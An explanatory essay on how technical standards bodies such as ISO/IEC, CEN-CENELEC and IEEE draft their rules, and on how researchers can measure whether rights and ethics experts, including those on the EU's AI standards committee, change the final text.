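# Do rights and ethics experts change the technical rules that engineering bodies write?

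## How a technical standard is written and where a non-engineer can take part

A technical standard is a published document of agreed rules for a product, system or process. Standards specify things such as the shape of a plug or the format of a web page, and some now cover how an organisation handles personal data or checks its software for discrimination. Following a standard is usually voluntary, unless a law or contract relies on it. The standards bodies ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) work worldwide, and CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has its own standards arm. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) write many of the rules for the Internet and the Web. In each body, a working group made up mostly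 of engineers drafts the text.

Standards bodies have also brought in rights and ethics experts, such as lawyers, ethicists, trade unionists and consumer advocates. In June 2016, for example, IEEE authorised a project on ethical concerns in system design, and ethicists joined engineers in the working group. The resulting standard, IEEE 7000, published in September 2021 (IEEE, 2021), describes how an organisation can find out which values matter to selected stakeholders, rank those values and trace them through to the design. Dates and membership lists cannot show whether the ethicists changed what the engineers would have written anyway. Their influence depends largely on what a participant can do at each stage, which sentences in the standard bind the user, and who votes.

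### The stages of a standard

A discrimination lawyer who wants a say in an international standard for software that ranks job applicants would follow the procedure in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the two bodies' joint rules (ISO/IEC, 2026). ISO and IEC previously kept separate supplements. The single text took effect on 5 October 2026, the date Rossi (2026) gave ISO's members in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*.

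A national standards body, the committee's secretariat or an international organisation with the highest liaison status can propose a new project, but a private individual cannot. The proposer nominates a project leader and must make every effort to attach a first draft, or at least an outline. The countries active in the committee, called "P-members", then vote, normally over 12 weeks. Approval requires two-thirds of those voting, and four or five of the countries in favour, depending on the committee's size, must also commit experts.

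By the time the lawyer joins, other people have chosen the subject, the project leader and probably the structure of the text. If the proposal covers only the accuracy of the ranking, unequal treatment of women and men may fall outside its scope, and widening that scope requires another two-thirds vote. She would do better to contact her national body while it is still deciding how to vote on the proposal.

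A non-engineer, such as a lawyer, can do most at the drafting stage. The experts in the working group propose wording, argue over it and agree a working draft by consensus, without counting votes. She sits in the working group in a personal capacity, even though a national body appointed her. Under the ISO/IEC rules, consensus means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides, case by case, which interests count and whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but may then record it and carry on. A lone objection therefore carries little weight, and a lawyer has a much better chance of shaping the standard if she proposes usable wording before the text is written.

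**Comments.** The draft then goes to the countries on the committee for comment, for eight weeks by default. The committee must respond to every comment. Comments come from national bodies and liaison organisations, so a non-engineer now needs one of them to send hers. The committee's chair can skip this stage if the working group already agrees.

The next stage is the enquiry, a 12-week vote open to all national bodies. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A negative vote counts only if technical comments accompany it, so the wording of a lawyer's objection matters. A lawyer can avoid a dispute over whether a comment is technical by writing "Clause 6 sets no limit on the difference in rejection rates; add the following sentence" instead of "This draft ignores the right to non-discrimination."

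In Europe the public enquiry also lasts 12 weeks, and CEN-CENELEC (2026) allow four more if a member asks before it opens. Anyone with an interest may read the draft and comment during the enquiry, the European Commission said in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The technical committee has to decide what to do about each comment.

**Final vote and publication.** Members vote on the draft as it stands, within six weeks at ISO and IEC and eight at CEN and CENELEC. The secretariat keeps any further comments for the next review. As an exception, CEN and CENELEC allow limited technical changes to prevent a deficient standard, if their Technical Board approves. If the enquiry vote was positive and led to no technical changes, the committee can send the standard to publication without a final vote. An expert who waits until this stage can do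 little except persuade national bodies to vote no.

**Review.** A first edition from ISO or IEC comes up for review within five years. The committee can then confirm it unchanged for up to 12 more years. European standards are reviewed at least every five years. If a review leads to a revision, the committee reopens the text and can start with the comments left over from the last round.

The office in Geneva cancels any ISO or IEC project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. This deadline gives project leaders some reason to drop a disputed clause instead of settling it.

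IEEE follows a similar order but with different rights to take part. Under the IEEE Standards Association's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, working group meetings are open to all interested parties, and the public can comment, without a vote, for 60 days after the ballot opens. The group that handles comments must record whether it accepted, revised or rejected each proposed change, and explain any revision or rejection. Once a draft reaches 75% approval, though, comments in later rounds may concern only changed passages, text those changes affect, and unresolved objections. A new rights objection at that point can be deferred until the next revision. Appeals don't remove this limit, because the board sends technical complaints back to the ordinary comment procedure.

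### Sentences that bind and sentences that do not

Getting a sentence into a standard is only part of the work, because its force depends on what kind of sentence it is. Separate drafting rules define the kinds. The European version, CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 3* (2019, since reissued), adapts the ISO/IEC text. A sentence with "shall" is a binding clause, which a user must meet to claim conformity. A sentence with "should" is a recommendation, and a note only explains. Binding clauses divide into process requirements, about what an organisation must do, and performance requirements, about what the system must achieve. A lawyer's concern could end up in any of these forms.

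| Kind of sentence | Example | What conformity demands |
|---|---|---|
| Binding clause, process requirement | The provider shall consult representatives of job applicants about differences in rejection rates between women and men, and shall record the result. | A consultation and a record |
| Binding clause, performance requirement | The rejection rates of equally qualified women and men shall differ by no more than two percentage points. | A measured result within the limit |
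| "Should" clause | The provider should compare the rejection rates of equally qualified women and men. | Nothing |
| Note | NOTE: Rejection rates can differ between women and men where past hiring data reflect discrimination. | Nothing |

A company could meet the process requirement in full without changing its software. The performance requirement applies to the software itself, but somebody has to justify the figure of two points and agree on how to decide who is "equally qualified". Engineers often resist such a clause because of these difficulties, not because they are hostile to equality. Changing "shall" to "should" in a disputed sentence, or moving the sentence into a note, is an easy compromise that keeps the expert's words but removes the duty.

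An ISO or IEC Technical Report is not allowed to contain requirements or recommendations, even if it discusses discrimination at length. Anyone offered a place on a project should therefore ask at the start what kind of document it will produce.

### Who may join and who votes

The bodies differ in whom they treat as a member, and so in whose support an expert needs.

| Body | Who drafts | Who decides on the text |
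|---|---|---|
| IEEE | Individuals; in some projects, organisations | A balloting group, with 75% approval |
| IETF | Any individual, with no membership | No formal vote; chairs judge "rough consensus" and a steering group approves |
| W3C | Representatives of member organisations, invited experts, W3C staff | Working groups seek consensus; member organisations review |
| ISO and IEC | Experts whom national bodies or liaison organisations appoint | National bodies, one vote each |
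| CEN and CENELEC | Experts whom national bodies or observer organisations appoint | National bodies, with weighted votes |

IEEE gives an ethicist the most direct vote. Anyone interested in or affected by a standard can pay a fee to join its balloting group before the ballot opens. To prevent one side from dominating, the IEEE Standards Association caps each category of interest, such as producers or users, at one-third of the group. However, it reserves no places for the people a system affects, and individual balloters classify themselves by technical background, which suits a human rights lawyer poorly.

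At W3C, a rights expert can take part through a member organisation or at the invitation of a working group. Membership is open to all entities, according to W3C's *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023), and each member has one representative on the Advisory Committee, which oversees the work. Invited experts are a separate type of participant and can help write a text without having a representative on that committee. W3C has since revised its process, and members received the new version for review in June 2025 (Jia, 2025, *Proposed W3C Process 2025*). PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates* describes a new procedure for refining a group's charter, which sets the group's scope, before members review it. This is W3C's equivalent of the proposal stage and an early opening for a rights expert.

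At ISO and IEC, non-engineers usually take part through their country's national standards body. A working group can also invite a guest, but only for two meetings. An international campaign group can apply for liaison status, but it must be non-profit, show relevant expertise and win the support of two-thirds of the participating members (P-members) that vote. Liaison organisations can send people to the working group, and their comments are treated the same as a country's, but they cannot vote.

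CEN and CENELEC have a comparable status for organisations that represent consumers, workers or environmental interests. With the Technical Board's approval, these organisations may send an observer to a technical committee and appoint experts to its working groups. Even so, in their work programme for 2026, CEN and CENELEC encourage such groups to take part through their national bodies. The voting rules support this advice, because an expert who has convinced the working group still needs several large countries to agree. A CEN standard needs 55% of the votes cast, from countries with at least 65% of the population of all those voting. A CENELEC standard needs a simple majority and 71% of the weighted votes. For standards that the European Commission has requested, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* adds a second count that includes only "Blue-type" members, broadly those from the EU and the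 European Economic Area. If the two counts still conflict after discussion, the second prevails.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requests in support of an EU law and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Under this method, which dates from 1985, the law states "essential requirements" and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies. The recitals of the governing regulation (European Union, 2012) call for precise requirements so that standards bodies do not misinterpret them. Laws that protect fundamental rights are often less precise. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. For software that ranks job applicants, much of the work of deciding what is appropriate falls to the people drafting the standard.

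Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission explains in its published answers on AI standards that this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the product must show that it breaks the law. Providers can comply in some other way, but then they have to prove compliance themselves. If our lawyer loses the argument over rejection rates and the Commission still cites the standard, a regulator who shares her view will have to prove that a product breaks the law even though it follows the standard.

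The European Commission has some control over the final standard. Its officials attend meetings of JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee for AI, as observers who do not draft, and it can refuse to cite a standard. It has found the international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management because the two are based on different ideas of risk. However, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with technical content as long as the procedure is lawful and the text matches the essential requirements. Its checklist for citation favours requirements on a product's design and properties over requirements on a company's competence or resources, which could count against some of the process requirements that rights experts often propose.

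A place in the working group is even more valuable because outsiders may have little to comment on until the public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that cooperate with them. In the 2024 Public.Resource.Org case, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission considers that the ruling does not cover drafts and minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the EU's Official Journal.

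### How a company ethics board differs

Companies also write rules for themselves, and some have set up ethics boards to advise on them. These boards may include the same kinds of people as a standards committee, but the company usually appoints the members, chooses the questions and makes the final decision on the text. Unless it has bound itself in writing, it doesn't have to follow the board's advice or even reply to it. At ISO, by contrast, a national body gets a vote, a reply to its comments and a right of appeal, even when it loses the vote.

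Standards bodies also have advisory groups, but a rights expert who joins one has a role closer to serving on a company's ethics board than on a working group. Under the ISO/IEC rules, an advisory group within a committee may propose wording for a standard but may not prepare the document, and it submits its results to the committee as recommendations. Change can come faster through an ethics board, because a company that agrees with its advisers can change an internal rule in a week, whereas an ISO project may take three years and then fail the vote.

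## How to tell whether an expert changed a rule

An expert on a working group or ethics board has influenced a rule if the final text differs from what the group would have written without that person. That alternative text doesn't exist, so every method of measuring influence needs a substitute for it. The weakest method is to count the seats that rights and ethics experts held. Asking the participants is a little better. A researcher can also trace a proposal from the written comment to the published sentence or, better still, compare the standard with an earlier or parallel one written by a group without such experts. The strongest method is to give two panels the same task and put the experts on only one of them.

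### Counting seats and asking participants

Seat counts are easy to collect, and organisations publish them. ANEC, a European consumer organisation, reports in its *Annual Review 2023-2024* (2024) that 65 of its representatives took part in 225 technical bodies of CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the European body for telecommunications standards. That is more than three bodies for each person. Researchers who study clinical guidelines, the documents that advise doctors on treatment, count seats too. Pfisterer‐Heise, Orduhan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient involvement in the development of clinical practice guidelines in Germany*, cite a 2018 finding that 58% of the German guidelines in one class had included a patient, 56% with a right to vote.

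The number of experts in a working group is more informative when it is low. If no trade unionist sat on the group, any union influence must have come through comments, votes or lobbying. A high number proves much less, because an expert can attend every meeting without changing a sentence of the rule.

The main reason to ask participants is that they can report conversations that left no written trace. The political scientist Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, calls the result "attributed influence" and warns that it measures perceptions. A campaign group may overstate its success to impress its members, or understate it so that opponents do not organise. On European trade policy, campaign groups complained that business had the real power, while business lobbyists complained about the campaign groups. Outside observers are also biased, because they tend to repeat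 common beliefs about who is powerful.

An interviewer can reduce these problems by asking participants to name a clause that changed and say how it read before the ethicists objected. The interviewer can then check the answer against the drafts. A general question, such as "Did the ethicists make a difference?", encourages participants to say yes out of politeness.

### Tracing a comment into the text

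To trace a change, the researcher starts from those drafts and records, for each comment, the original sentence, the proposed change, the committee's reply, and the wording in the next draft and in the published standard. Standards bodies already keep much of this material. IEEE, for example, records the reply to each comment. Consumer, environmental and union organisations with a formal role at CEN and CENELEC can submit an Opinion on a draft standard. CEN's *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization* includes a template for these Opinions, in which the organisation states how it took part and what comments it has already made.

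The fullest example from a standards body concerns ISO 26000, ISO's guidance on social responsibility. In *Stakeholders' Influence and Contribution to Social Standards Development*, Balzarova and Castka (2012) compared 2,052 comments on one working draft with the draft that followed. They coded each comment as accepted, neutral or not accepted, and both coded the same random fifth to check that they agreed. By their counts, the drafters accepted 27% of the comments from industry, 30% from consumer representatives, 28% from labour and 25% from non-governmental organisations. These rates were close, but industry filed 683 comments and labour only 89, so the researchers concluded that industry had the most influence through volume.

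That conclusion goes further than the coding allows. Balzarova and Castka counted a comment as accepted if it supported a passage in the draft and the passage stayed, so a comment asking for no change could count the same as one that added a paragraph. More than half the comments aimed to improve the text's content, often through small changes of wording. Results varied on disputed points. The next draft covered how organisations govern themselves, which non-governmental organisations wanted and industry did not. Consumer representatives mostly failed to get certification, in which an independent body would check whether an organisation complied. ISO had dropped certification before it set up the working group, so the comment log does not include the decision that mattered most to these representatives.

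The kind of sentence that changes can matter more than the number of changes. Campbell, Tabiri‐Essuman and colleagues (2016), in *Public consultation changes guidance on the use of health‐care interventions*, examined 183 consultations by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the UK's health service on medical procedures. NICE changed the draft after 136 of them (74.3%), but most changes were to descriptive passages. The main recommendation, which says for example whether doctors may use a procedure normally or only in research, moved to a different category in five cases (2.7%). Relatively few responses challenged the main recommendation, so the low figure does not prove that NICE ignored its critics.

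Language models now allow tracing on a much larger scale. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used them to link 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations to the provisions they addressed. Where an agency had modified a provision, 10.8% of the matched comments had their wording taken directly into the rule, compared with 26% for newly added provisions. People reviewed 70 cases without knowing the model's labels and confirmed 80% of those the model had marked as direct borrowing.

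These percentages cover only provisions that an agency modified or added, so they are not the odds that an ordinary comment succeeds. In the same data, agencies left about 80,000 proposed provisions as they were and modified about 12,000. Matching words also don't prove that a particular comment caused a change, because two commenters may have sent in the same sentence, or the agency's lawyers may have taken it from the statute that the commenter was quoting. A standards body could apply the method to its own comment logs, which are small enough for a person to check every match.

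Tracing misses influence that happened off the record. A phone call to the project leader leaves no entry, so a strict researcher will report no influence even if the call changed the rule. Dür therefore suggests combining tracing with a comparison of what each group wanted and what it got. The comparison picks up influence through any channel, but it also credits groups that were merely lucky. Since tracing tends to underestimate influence and the comparison to overestimate it, the truth probably lies between the two results.

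### An invented comment log

The log below is invented. It covers the comments on a draft standard for software that ranks job applicants, with the accepted comments sorted by the part of the draft that each one changed.

| Invented data | Rights experts | Company experts |
|---|---|---|
| Comments filed | 40 | 100 |
| Comments accepted | 28 (70%) | 50 (50%) |
| Accepted changes outside binding clauses | 26 (20 to wording, 6 in notes) | 38 |
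| Accepted changes to binding clauses | 2 | 12 |
| Binding changes per comment filed | 5% | 12% |

Companies' comments were more than twice as likely as rights experts' comments to produce a binding change, although fewer of them succeeded overall (50%, against 70% for the experts). Of the experts' 28 successful comments, 20 only improved the wording, six went into notes, and two changed what a user of the standard has to do. The companies made 12 changes of that last kind. A chair who wanted to show that the committee had listened to the experts would quote the overall success rates, which also count changes to wording and notes.

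Suppose one of the two binding changes makes providers keep records of each ranking, which the law already required. The group would have had to write that clause anyway, so the rights experts' own effect falls to one binding change in 40 comments, or 2.5%. A fair comparison applies the same test to the companies' 12 changes, since some of those may also repeat the law or fix an obvious drafting error.

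The gap between 5% and 12% may also be partly due to chance. If the 14 binding changes had been spread at random among the 140 comments, the rights experts would have had two or fewer about 18% of the time. A single log of this size is not enough to show that the committee favoured companies.

The number of binding changes is also a poor measure of their importance. A single clause limiting the difference in rejection rates between women and men could matter more to applicants than all 12 company changes together, so anyone evaluating the log has to read the clauses. The log may also miss changes that the experts prevented. If a company asked the group to delete the duty to test for discrimination, and the lawyer persuaded the group to keep it, the log would show a rejected company comment but no success for the lawyer. Dür describes the same difficulty in lobbying, where an interest group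 can appear to lose and still have prevented a worse outcome.

### What else could explain a change

A new law is the easiest alternative explanation to check, because laws have dates and published texts. The evaluator compares the clause with the law's wording and with the draft as it stood before the law passed. The expert may still deserve some credit. For example, if the law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and the expert persuades the group to require a specific test, the expert deserves credit for the test but not for the accuracy requirement itself.

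**Pressure from a regulator** leaves fewer traces. A working group that expects the European Commission to refuse to cite its standard may add a clause before any official asks for it. Dür gives the example of farm policy, where the Commission probably shapes its proposals to suit farm lobbies before they say anything. Minutes can help if they show whether the group discussed a regulator's likely reaction before or after the expert proposed the clause. The expert's influence and the regulator's are sometimes hard to separate because the expert alerted the regulator.

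Engineers may also have agreed with the expert from the start. Security engineers will readily accept a privacy lawyer's proposal to use encryption, so she can have a high acceptance rate but little influence. The best evidence of what the engineers already thought is a draft from before she joined. A convenor can create similar evidence by asking all members to write down their positions on the main questions before the first meeting. Members sometimes state positions for tactical reasons, but a written position is still better evidence than a recollection two years later.

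The fourth problem is selection. A company or committee secretariat that invites outside experts can pick people who already share its views, and the text will then match their advice even if they had no influence on it. When the acceptance rate is very high, an evaluator should ask who nominated the experts and whether they ever opposed a clause that the organisation wanted. Selection can mislead even when everybody acts in good faith. An organisation that has already decided to take discrimination seriously is more likely to invite a discrimination lawyer, and it might have written a similar clause without her.

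### Comparing with a text written without the experts

Comparing a standard with its earlier edition keeps the subject the same, and often much of the committee. But new laws, scandals and technical advances between the two editions also cause differences, which an evaluator can easily attribute to the new members. Comparing it with a parallel standard from the same years avoids this problem, but that standard usually comes from another body with different members and a different legal setting. For example, the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's purposes, so a European standard on quality management would have to differ from it even if no rights expert had taken part.

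In medicine, *Patient Engagement and Multidisciplinary Involvement Has an Impact on Clinical Guideline Development* (Moayyedi, Marsiglio and colleagues, 2019) compared two unusually closely matched guidelines on irritable bowel syndrome, one Canadian and one American. Both panels used the same evidence reviews, grading system and methodologist, and they met within a week of each other. The American panel consisted of ten gastroenterologists. The Canadian panel had six gastroenterologists, two general practitioners, a psychologist, a psychiatrist, the methodologist and a patient.

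Both guidelines addressed 15 statements, and the researchers judged 14 of them to be the same or similar. The exception concerned rifaximin, an antibiotic that the Americans suggested for some patients. The Canadians made no recommendation on it. The patient on the Canadian panel had argued that people associate antibiotics with infection, so a prescription would give them the wrong idea of their illness, and the general practitioners found this persuasive. Only the Canadian panel heard this argument, which makes the case for influence stronger than the difference in the text alone would. Still, nobody can separate the patient's effect from that of the general practitioners.

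Ten Canadian statements had no American counterpart, and five American ones had no Canadian counterpart. Some of these differences arose because one of the drugs that only the Canadians assessed was not on sale in the United States. Under a stricter comparison, fewer than 14 statements would count as similar, because the 14 include one on a constipation drug that the Americans "recommend" and the Canadians only "suggest", which is a weaker endorsement in guideline language. Likewise, a change from "shall" to "should" counts as a difference between two technical standards.

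All ten members of the Canadian panel who replied to the researchers' survey said that the patient's involvement was valuable. They may well be right, but someone who had seen only the survey would have expected more than one conflicting conclusion.

### Two panels on the same task

The nearest thing to a controlled experiment is also from medicine. For *Impact of patient involvement on clinical practice guideline development*, Armstrong, Mullins and colleagues (2018) set up two American Academy of Neurology panels. Each had to draft the questions for a guideline on amyloid PET, a brain scan that can help diagnose Alzheimer's disease. One panel had eight physicians. The other had four physicians, a person with mild cognitive impairment, the spouses of two people with cognitive problems and an advocate from the Alzheimer's Association. The physicians drew sealed envelopes, sorted by role,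 to determine their panel. Both panels received the same three pages of reading and the same training, then worked in separate rooms.

The two panels asked largely similar questions and listed similar benefits and harms. The main difference concerned outcomes. For people who did not yet have dementia, the physicians-only panel asked whether the scan would predict a later diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia. The mixed panel asked whether people would develop cognitive impairment 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 years after the scan, and how fast they would decline. The patient had said in the meeting that he or she needed such information to plan the years ahead. Physicians on the panel also supported the time points, so they share the credit with the patient.

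Other results give less support to the idea that including patients makes a guideline more attentive to patients. Only the physicians-only panel wrote a question about quality of life and the cost of having the scan. The mixed panel discussed benefits and harms but decided to leave them out of its questions. It drafted eight questions and the other panel drafted four, but the other panel had combined several patient groups in each question, so the difference in number means little. The mixed panel also met for 4 hours 11 minutes, 76 minutes longer than the other. The patient and the other lay members spoke 14% of the words, the same share as the physicians without specialist knowledge on the other panel, so a measure based on that share would have found no difference between them.

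The study had only one panel of each kind, so one forceful physician could account for some of the contrast. The participants knew the aim, and the researchers knew which transcript came from which panel. The experiment also ended once the panels had set their questions, before either had recommended anything. Moayyedi and colleagues later described it as a case of patients changing recommendations, which it did not test. It supports the narrower finding that patients affected which outcomes a guideline would look for.

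Later work has added a little. Armstrong, Gronseth and colleagues (2019), in *Participation and consultation engagement strategies have complementary roles*, returned to the same guideline to compare a seat on the panel with consultation, and concluded that each contributes something different. Lytvyn, Petkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Protocol*, a plan for a systematic review of the subject, summarise a study by Fraenkel and colleagues that compared a panel dominated by physicians with one made up entirely of patients. On 18 questions with reasonably good evidence, the patients made 16 recommendations. Thirteen pointed the same way as the physician-dominated panel's, and ten of those had the same strength, so the panels mostly agreed but differed in direction or strength on six recommendations.

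Such comparisons are rare. A 2020 review, *How to identify, incorporate and report patient preferences in clinical guidelines*, found few studies that explicitly evaluated the effect of patients' preferences. It did find three in which patients and clinicians nominated or prioritised different topics, which suggests that outsiders may matter most before drafting begins. In 2025, *Sports Pre‐Participation Evaluation in Healthy Adults* still described the literature on the impact of consumer involvement in guideline development as scarce.

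There is more research on the professional mix of panels. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) collected studies of health care panels that used structured methods to reach agreement. Twenty-two studies compared members within a panel, and 30 compared panels. Practitioners who perform a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than those who do not, and people who were subject to performance criteria were more critical of those criteria. There was no clear pattern by members' nationality. Apart from medical specialty, Hutchings and Raine found little general evidence on how a panel's composition affects its judgments. They still preferred mixed panels because they can take account of a wider range of opinions.

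### From clinical guidelines to engineering standards

The finding about performance criteria probably carries over best to standards working groups. Companies' engineers would have to meet the clauses a group writes, just as those practitioners had to meet the criteria, so they would probably judge strict clauses more harshly than a discrimination lawyer would. The result on specialty also suggests that a lawyer's professional knowledge could shift a group's judgment, much as knowledge from another medical specialty can.

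The effects may differ in size between guideline panels and standards working groups. Lay members held half the seats on the mixed dementia panel, while a working group on AI might have one or two lawyers among dozens of engineers. Guideline panels usually work from a shared review of the evidence, but there is often no such review for disputes about an acceptable error rate. Panel members may have professional loyalties, but many working group members are employed by companies that will have to pay for compliance. National bodies then vote on the group's draft. These differences make it harder for an outsider to change a binding clause than to add an outcome to a list of research questions. But a lawyer can argue that a draft would let companies break the law, and patients on a guideline panel rarely have an argument like that.

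Evidence from closer to engineering, such as the experiments on eliciting values related to the IEEE 7000 series or Stanford's ethics review of research proposals, does not include a comparison of two standards working groups. A standards body could probably run one with few people and little time, since the dementia study needed only 19 people and a day. Before any draft exists, the body would give several pairs of small groups the same brief, such as writing the clauses on unequal rejection rates, and assign the engineers to groups at random. One group in each pair would include rights experts. Assessors who did not know which group had written which text would then count the binding clauses that differed and check whether each was a testable requirement. With only one pair, the body could not separate the rights experts' effect from that of a persuasive engineer. The results would apply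 only to the drafting stage, so the body would still have to trace the surviving clauses through the comments and the vote.

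## What a seat on the committee costs and allows

Estimates differ on how many seats rights and ethics experts hold on JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, examined a sample of 143 members for a January 2025 report and found that 55% came from companies and consultancies and 9% from civil society. Based on the committee's survey of its own members that spring, the European Commission reports that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half.

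### Two counts of the same committee

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | The committee's own survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Report of January 2025 | Questionnaire of March 2025 |
| People counted | A sample of 143 members | 146 replies from 195 eligible members |
| Who did the sorting | The Observatory | The members who replied |
| Consultants | Counted with companies | Could describe themselves as independent |
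| Result | 55% companies and consultancies, 9% civil society | More than half civil society, public authorities, academics and independents |

The two results are closer than they look. If 55% of the Observatory's sample came from companies and consultancies, reclassifying seven or eight people would put that group in the minority. Consultants could easily account for that many. The Observatory counts a self-employed consultant with corporate clients as business, but the same person may well have ticked "independent" in a questionnaire about the interests members represent.

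The 49 members who did not reply add more uncertainty. Suppose that 74 of the 146 who replied, the smallest possible majority, were outside business. If all the nonrespondents worked for companies, the share outside business would fall to 38% of all 195 members. If none of them did, it would rise to 63%.

The Commission's figure of "more than half" also combines groups as different as ministry officials, computer science professors and freelance consultants, none of whom need to know anything about discrimination law. The civil society share could be 9% in both counts, but outsiders cannot check because CEN and CENELEC keep the survey's full results on an online platform that requires a personal login. The Commission holds no official statistics of its own, and the membership list on the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

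The national committees matter as much as JTC 21, because national bodies cast the votes. According to Euronews (2025), the Observatory found that experts representing corporate interests made up 56% of the national AI standards group in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. A rights expert who persuades the European working group may therefore also have to persuade a national committee where at least half the members represent corporate interests.

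The Commission does not regard a strong industry presence as a fault. It told the European Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people, and that private companies are the main users of harmonised standards because they seek the legal certainty that comes with the presumption of conformity. Both are good reasons to include companies. An engineer who has tested a ranking system knows which measurements are feasible, and a standard cannot protect people if no company can follow it.

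They are weaker as a defence of any particular balance. The people whom a system ranks or rejects don't use the standard, but they bear the consequences if it is too lenient. Some of the necessary expertise is also legal, because someone has to decide which differences between groups of applicants count as discrimination before an engineer can measure them.

### What it takes to use a seat

Time is the largest burden on members. The Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. When the Commission answered the Ombudsman in February 2026, it had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act. An expert who joined at the start had by then worked for more than four years on texts that still had no legal effect. The committee also runs several working groups at once, along with task groups that may meet monthly.

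A company can treat committee work as part of an employee's job, and in return it learns about the rules early. A campaign group has to take the hours from its other work. At a hearing in March 2026, Guido De Jongh, an adviser to the European Trade Union Confederation, said the fees that standards bodies charge participants are also a barrier for non-commercial organisations. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, published highlights of the hearing (EESC, 2026).

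EU grants cover part of the cost for four organisations that the standardisation regulation recognises in its Annex III. The Commission gave these yearly averages for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
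| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

These sums are small for the amount of work the organisations try to cover. ANEC's average grant comes to about €6,000 a year for each of the 225 technical bodies it covers. The organisation for small companies receives more than four times as much as the one for workers. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the regulation found that EU funding offsets most of the four organisations' costs and had grown between 2015 and 2023. It also listed remaining difficulties, such as the length of the process, the cost of taking part, how standards bodies govern themselves, and a lack of awareness and skills.

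Groups outside the four have less to rely on. The Commission names three that take an active part in JTC 21: 5Rights, which works on children's rights online; Equinet, the network of Europe's equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. The EU has funded some activities to help civil society and small companies take part, but project grants end on a fixed date and the drafting may continue after that.

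Some of these difficulties predate the AI Act. In 2023, while EU legislators were still negotiating it, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed people about the barriers to civil society's participation in standards. Those barriers already included lack of time and unfamiliarity with the procedure. The four grants help with the lack of time but do little for a lawyer who has never written a technical clause.

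Drafting skill is scarce among the engineers too. In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission and its research centre reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the AI Act. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Their checklist calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. Rights experts who can write to that specification give the group a skill it needs, and those who can only identify what is missing depend on an engineer to draft the text.

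### Leadership posts without a vote

None of the four organisations can vote on a European standard, but some hold posts in the committee. SBS convenes JTC 21's Working Group 2, which develops the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC has led a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023, and ANEC now co-chairs it. ANEC has experts in every working group and in April 2025 held the first meeting of its own task force on AI and consumers.

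These posts are unequal. A convenor runs the meetings in which experts agree the wording, and can decide how long a disputed clause stays on the agenda. Only one of the four organisations has such a post. It represents small businesses, and a small provider of AI systems may want lighter duties than a consumer group does. The task group on inclusiveness writes no standards. It ran the 2025 survey, proposed measures to widen participation, and helps to produce a newsletter that anyone can read. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reached its eleventh edition that November, and CEN and CENELEC say it has about 500 subscribers. Leading this group lets an organisation help others to take part, but gives it no control over a binding clause.

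A seat also puts members in contact with the officials who will later judge the text. The Commission has seven observers at JTC 21, who explain the law to the experts. Five of them come from the AI Office unit that supervises how the AI Act is applied. If a lawyer shows the observers that a draft falls short of the Act, they can raise the problem long before the Commission decides whether to cite the standard. This may be the most useful thing a non-voting member can do, but it works only for arguments about what the law requires.

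The environmental organisation ECOS (2025) wants more than this. Its response to the Commission's consultation on the regulation asked for stable funding and for alternatives to traditional voting that would compensate for civil society's limited representation. ANEC argues that consumer and other public-interest representation remains limited in many national committees, in a position that CEN and CENELEC themselves published (CEN-CENELEC, *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*). CEN and CENELEC can reply that national bodies already speak for all the interests in their countries, but where ANEC is right, the national vote doesn't make up for the missing European one.

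Trade unions may instead value a seat because it helps them keep some subjects out of the standard. The EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* calls for more participation by unions and civil society, but it also insists that standards must not regulate workers' rights, working conditions or collective bargaining. If a union succeeds in keeping a subject out, no clause in the standard will show its influence, so you probably couldn't detect that influence from a comment log.

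### What members may not tell outsiders

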